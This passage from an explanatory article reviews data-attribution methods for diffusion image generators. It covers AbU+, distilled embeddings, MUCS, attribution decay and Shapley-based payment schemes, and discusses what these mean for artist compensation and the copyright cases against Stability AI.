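Computing time is the biggest practical obstacle. Making the MSCOCO model unlearn a picture takes about two minutes, but computing the loss on every training image takes hours. In the team's later measurements, a full query took 2.28 hours on one A100, while generating the picture took 21.5 seconds. With Stable Diffusion, scoring 100,000 candidate images took 15 hours. At that rate, one processor would need almost seven years per generated picture to score all 400 million images in LAION-400M.

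### 2025: distilling the rankings into an embedding

*Fast Data Attribution* aims to get most of AbU's accuracy at the speed of similarity search. Wang and colleagues first improved AbU, then trained an embedding to reproduce its rankings.

The improved version, AbU+, replaces the diagonal approximation of $F$, which ignores how parameters act together, with a better one called EK-FAC. EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of $F$ with two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the tables hold about two million numbers instead of a trillion. EK-FAC then uses sampled gradients to correct the scale of this approximation. AbU+ raised the loss by 5.83 at K = 500 and 10.70 at K = 4,000, and at K = 4,000 its lead over D-TRAK is well outside the error bars. It also nearly closed the gap with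 D-TRAK in pixel change, scoring 7.54 against 7.82.

To train the embedding, the team generated 5,000 pictures with the MSCOCO model. For each one, they used DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training images and ranked these with AbU+. They then trained a small three-layer network on top of two existing embeddings, DINO's for the image and CLIP's for the caption. If $r$ is the cosine similarity between the new embeddings of a generated picture and a training image, the predicted rank is

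$$\hat\pi=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ar+b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The target is the AbU+ rank divided by the number of candidates, so it runs from nearly 0 for the most influential image to 1 for the least. A tenth of the time, the training program draws an image from outside the 10,000 and assigns it the worst rank, so that the network also learns to recognise irrelevant images.

Once the embeddings of the training images are in storage, tracing a new picture is an ordinary similarity search. The team repeated the leave-K-out test on the same 110 pictures:

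| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Loss rise, K = 500 | K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbU+ | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| AbU | 2.28 hours | 438 MB | 5.57 | 9.78 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Distilled embedding | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| Untuned DINO | 11.6 milliseconds | 354 MB | 4.76 | 8.06 |

The distilled embedding is more than 400,000 times faster than AbU+. Measured from the random baseline of 3.5, it keeps about three quarters of AbU+'s effect at K = 500, while untuned DINO gets a little over half. It is also close to D-TRAK, which takes about 2,500 times as long and needs more storage than the training images (19 GB). But producing the AbU+ rankings beforehand took 1,250 processor-hours, as much as answering about 550 queries with AbU+ directly, so the embedding saves computation only for someone tracing more pictures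 than that.

The embedding keeps only ranks, so it can't show whether one image mattered slightly more than another or a hundred times more, or whether the influence was concentrated in a few images or spread over thousands. The team also tried to predict the scores themselves, but the resulting rankings barely agreed with AbU+. They scored 0.009 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, while the version trained on ranks scored 0.724.

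The embedding also learns AbU+'s errors, which matters most for Stable Diffusion. For that model, the team took real users' prompts and pictures, used CLIP to shortlist 100,000 LAION images for each picture, and ranked all or some of them with AbU+. Ranking images to train and test this version took more than 17,000 processor-hours. Tuning improved how well the embedding predicted AbU+'s rankings for new pictures, but without retraining Stable Diffusion, the team could not check whether those rankings were right.

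On Stable Diffusion, AbU+ favoured images that matched the words of the prompt over images that resembled the generated picture. For one prompt that mentioned magical owls, it ranked owl scenes highly even though the picture contained no owls. The owl images may have influenced the picture through the prompt, or AbU+ may overrate captions because it changes only the matrices that take in text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify these attributions.

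The method can also miss influential images in LAION-400M because it ranks only the 100,000 images that CLIP shortlists, or 0.025% of the dataset. On MSCOCO, ranking only the 10,000 nearest images did little harm at K = 500 and 1,000, but those 10,000 images made up over 8% of the training set.

### Rival methods in 2026

A later test was less favourable to AbU. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, re-implemented it at Sony AI and tested it on three datasets by removing the images it ranked highest and retraining. On their scale, 0.5 means no better than random removal and 1 is perfect. AbU scored between 0.51 and 0.55, while their own method, MUCS, scored between 0.76 and 0.90. MUCS also unlearns the generated picture, but it keeps training on real images as it does so, and it uses identical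 noise to measure each image's loss before and after. Their version of AbU chose many of the same images whatever the picture, with an overlap of 26% to 40% between pictures, against 2% for random choices. This suggests that it mostly found images the model easily gets worse at, whatever picture it unlearns. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2024 tests, but the set-up was different. The models made pictures only 32 or 64 pixels wide, Serrà and colleagues tuned AbU's settings on just one of the datasets, and they removed the top images for 20 pictures at once. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, then beat MUCS on two of the three datasets with a gradient-based method, which they distilled into an embedding that also answers in milliseconds. They did not test AbU.

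## 2026: can attribution support credit, payment and copyright claims?

Wang and colleagues presented their faster tracing method in 2025 as a step towards paying the people whose images train the models. Text-to-image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so tracing that needs hours of processor time would cost far more than the service charges. The method's distilled embedding largely solves this cost problem, but it doesn't determine how to divide the money.

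### From rankings to payments

Dividing a payment among training images requires an estimate of each image's share. If a generated picture earns ten cents, the top-ranked training image could be owed nine cents or a hundredth of a cent. The distilled embedding gives only a ranking. The soft scores from 2023 are percentages, but the team fitted them to pictures with known exemplars. Dividing each image's AbU score by the total would also give percentages, but the leave-K-out tests only checked whether the top images mattered as a group, not whether an image with twice the score mattered twice as much.

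A payment scheme also needs a total for each artist or photo agency, which usually supplies many images. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which adding up the scores of individual images often underestimated the group's true influence. For instance, if one photographer took both of the interchangeable tower photographs, the leave-one-out scores of the two images would add up to zero.

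The payments would also be tiny. If a company paid out the full ten cents and split it equally among 500 influential images, the payment for each would be 0.02 cents.

In 2024, Jiachen T. Wang, Boaz Barak and colleagues formally proposed sharing a generator's revenue among data contributors according to their Shapley values, a measure of each contributor's influence. Lu and colleagues point out that this relies on retraining the model for different groups of contributors, which is feasible only when there are few contributors.

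### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that an output often has no identifiable sources. Paying people for their influence on an output assumes that it does have them. Dai and Gifford remove one unit of training data at a time, where a unit is a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. Removing a unit changes the model's pictures less as the number of training images grows, an effect they call attribution decay.

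To avoid retraining a model for every unit of training data they remove, Dai and Gifford built ensembles of diffusion models, each trained separately on a different part of the data. At every denoising step, the program averages the models' predictions. To remove a unit, Dai and Gifford switch off every model that trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same noise and prompt.

This works because each unit goes to a different combination of components. With four components and two per unit, there are six combinations. Suppose unit A goes to components 1 and 2, and unit B to components 1 and 3. Switching off 1 and 2 removes A completely, but B's influence survives in component 3, and the other four units also keep at least one component. The number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. Most of the ensembles in an earlier account of the method, *Ablation Based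 Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), had 22 components, which is enough for 705,432 units if each goes to eleven components.

If $y$ is the original picture and $y_{-i}$ is the version without unit $i$, the picture's "counterfactual radius" is

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

where $d$ is the distance between two pictures, either pixel by pixel or by meaning, using embeddings from an open version of CLIP. A small radius means that no single unit made much difference.

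Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images of digits, clothing, objects, faces and art. The average radius fell roughly as a power law of training-set size, so each doubling shrank it by about the same proportion. The fit was good for pixel distance ($R^2=0.85$) and looser for distance in meaning ($R^2=0.59$). The radius also shrank under two other measures, including LPIPS, which Efros and Richard Zhang helped develop in 2018.

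They also tested whether the ensembles were causing the effect by training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time. The radius still fell. It might also have fallen because one unit is a smaller fraction of a larger collection, so they divided the digits at random into 96 units and always removed one ninety-sixth of the data. The radius fell again as the collection grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell in models that took text prompts.

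Dai and Gifford also tested attribution by similarity. They matched each generated picture to its closest training image, removed that image's unit and regenerated the picture. They counted the match as false if the new picture was still closest to the removed image, and corrected for matches that change by chance. Suppose the match stays the same 60% of the time when they remove the matched image's unit, and 80% when they remove an unrelated one. The false attribution rate is then $0.6/0.8$, or 75%.

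The rate rose almost steadily with training-set size in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing. For one image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged. This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on similarity search, including the 2023 embeddings. But Dai and Gifford tested only general-purpose similarity measures, not embeddings tuned for attribution, and they did not test AbU.

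### How far the finding goes

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single unit is "practically impossible" for today's diffusion models. They are extrapolating, since their largest training set had 162,770 images and some commercial models are trained on about a billion. The trend supports their conclusion, but with exceptions. Other researchers have found that models trained on that many images produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs, and Dai and Gifford accept that a large model can still produce an attributable picture.

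There is less evidence about artists than about images and people. Only two of the 24 ensembles used artists as units, one with 1,336 artworks and the other with 50,000. The two sets came from different collections, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the kind of art. The text-prompt tests used photographs of faces, so they don't cover prompts that name an illustrator to get that illustrator's style. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a model that can still produce something like a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. That's plausible for Picasso, because many others have imitated him, but much less so for an illustrator with few imitators.

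"Unattributable" is also a matter of degree. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, Dai and Gifford found that only 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever unit they removed. In the other tests the pictures changed a little, so someone has to decide how small a change still counts as unattributable.

The finding is compatible with the leave-K-out results. Wang and colleagues removed at least 500 images that a method had picked for one picture, whereas Dai and Gifford removed one unit at a time. Even the units holding a ninety-sixth of the data were random groups, and random removal had little effect on MSCOCO too. A well-chosen group can therefore matter a great deal even when no single member does. Dai and Gifford agree that their results don't rule out attribution to groups. They suspect that decay happens because large collections repeat features many times. If so,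 removing duplicates before training might make outputs easier to attribute.

This complicates payment, though, because the 500 photographs behind a picture may belong to hundreds of photographers, and the company could have done without any one of them.

### Dividing credit among interchangeable images

Suppose ten training images by ten photographers all show the same kind of gate, and any one of them is enough for the model to draw it. As with the two tower photographs, leave-one-out gives every photographer a score of zero.

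The Shapley value, by contrast, is each image's average contribution when the images are added to the training set in a random order. The first image enables the model to draw the gate, and the other nine add nothing. Each image has a one-in-ten chance of coming first, so each gets 1/10 of the credit, and the shares add up to the whole.

Both calculations are valid. Leave-one-out measures what the company would lose if one photographer refused to take part, which is roughly that photographer's bargaining power when negotiating alone. The Shapley value divides what the company gains from having all of them. Someone who thinks pay should follow scarcity might prefer leave-one-out, while someone who thinks joint contributors should share what they made possible will prefer the Shapley value, and more data or computing power won't resolve that disagreement.

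The Shapley value also depends on whether credit is divided among images or among photographers. If one photographer supplied nine of the ten images and another supplied one, they get 90% and 10% when credit is divided among images, but half each when it is divided among photographers. Dividing it among images also rewards people for uploading near-duplicates.

SurrogateSHAP is an attempt to estimate Shapley values for contributors without all the retraining. It requires each contributor to have a label that appears in prompts, such as an artist's name. To estimate how a model trained on only some of the artists' work would perform, Lu and colleagues prompt the full model with only those artists' names and score the resulting pictures. They do this for a few hundred groups of artists, train a set of decision trees to predict the score from the artists in the group, and calculate the Shapley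 values from the trees.

They tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists, with a program rating how attractive the model's pictures were. Evaluating each group of artists took about 11 minutes, compared with 129 minutes for fine-tuning a new model. They then added up the artists' values in new groups and compared the totals with the ratings of models fine-tuned on those groups. The rank correlation was 0.39, about twice that of the next-best method, while leave-one-out scored about zero. This is a clear improvement, but 0.39 is still a weak basis for deciding what an artist earns.

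These values describe an artist's contribution to the model's average output, so they could help divide a pool of subscription revenue but can't show who influenced a particular picture. The shortcut also misses some influence. If Gauguin's paintings helped the model learn to paint in Van Gogh's style, Gauguin gets no credit for pictures prompted with Van Gogh's name, because the full model has already learned from both. A large share of the images on the web also have captions that don't name the maker.

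### Copyright in training and in outputs

Copyright claims against image generators concern two acts. A company copies images when it collects them and trains a model on them, which may infringe copyright whatever the model later produces. In the United States, the usual defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A generated picture may also infringe if it reproduces protected parts of someone's work. Attribution matters mostly for claims about generated pictures, because claims about training depend on whether the company copied the image at all.

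Without direct proof of copying, an American claimant usually relies on access and similarity. Access means the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. The similarities must be unlikely to be coincidental and must involve protected expression. Copyright doesn't protect a general style, so a training image can strongly influence an output without the output infringing its copyright.

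This distinction has already come up in a newer case, in which EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 car photographs. In October 2026, the three companies asked the court to dismiss the claims, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). They argued that training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look". If the court accepts the second argument, proof that EVOX's photographs influenced the outputs won't be enough to show that the outputs infringe its copyright.

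Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability appears to refute a claim of access, and they cite a guide to clean-room evidence. In a clean room, engineers who have never seen a rival's code write their own, so any resemblance can't come from copying. Similarly, if an ensemble produces the same picture with the claimant's work switched off, the company can argue that the work wasn't needed.

But a clean room is persuasive because engineers who had never seen the original wrote the actual product. In the ensemble test, the customer's picture came from a model trained on the claimant's work, and the reduced ensemble, which excludes that work, exists only for comparison. The test shows that the model could have produced the picture without the work, which is weaker than showing that it did. In the example of the ten gates, the model may have learned from every photograph. The argument would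 be much stronger if the company sold pictures made by the reduced ensemble. Gifford told MIT that companies need to revise their models along these lines before claiming that their outputs aren't derivative.

Copies of an artwork can also complicate copyright claims. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asks what would happen if a company removed all of David Hockney's work from the training data. Dai replied that the model could still learn to make something like Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other traces of it. Yavuz thinks the company could then argue that it hadn't infringed, since the original was never in the data. That argument seems doubtful, at least in Britain, where the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers indirect as well as direct copying.

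Yavuz also points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model. If training counts as infringement, Dai said, it is "sort of ironic" that more infringement in training makes the output less infringing.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was more cautious in comments to MIT. He said that working attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, but that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. On that view, attribution decay removes a possible form of evidence but doesn't give companies a defence.

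### Two cases against Stability AI

Neither of the two best-known cases has depended on attribution so far. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which artists filed in January 2023, copyright claims are proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Judge William Orrick extended the timetable in September 2026. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and the summary judgment hearing is set for 29 September 2027, with no trial date. Either side would naturally introduce any attribution evidence in its expert reports.

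The High Court ruled on the British case in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, but that Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of Getty's works.

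That question is about what the model contains, so knowing which photographs influenced a picture wouldn't have answered it. The ruling is also in some tension with Efros's description of generative AI as a kind of data storage, although he was making a scientific comparison, not a legal claim about copies. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

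### Who can run the tests

Wang and colleagues assume access to all the training images, the model's parameters and its training loss. Researchers can get these for Stable Diffusion, whose parameters and main source of training data have been public. An artist who suspects that a closed commercial generator was trained on their work usually has none of them. A court can order the company to disclose them to the artist's experts, but that helps only artists who can afford to sue.

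Dai and Gifford's test depends even more on the developer, who has to build the model as an ensemble from the start and would also choose the units, the measure of distance and the cutoff. A developer who wanted to report low influence could test single images instead of whole artists, since removing one painting usually changes less than removing all of a painter's work.

With the right access, attribution can help trace a fault in a model to its source. Lu and colleagues examined a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. In the images it generated, sex and melanoma had a correlation of 0.21, when there should have been almost none. Using SurrogateSHAP, they identified one hospital as the main cause. Many of that hospital's images contained body hair, which was associated with male patients, and dark pigmentation, which is associated with melanoma. When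 they trained the model without that hospital's images, the correlation fell to nearly zero. Removing instead the hospital with the strongest link between sex and melanoma in its records only reduced the correlation to 0.11.

The first step of that audit needs less access than AbU does, because SurrogateSHAP works from pictures generated with each contributor's label. An outsider could attempt it by prompting the model, if they knew the labels and how common each was. Confirming the result required retraining the model without the suspect hospital's data, which only someone with the training data could do.
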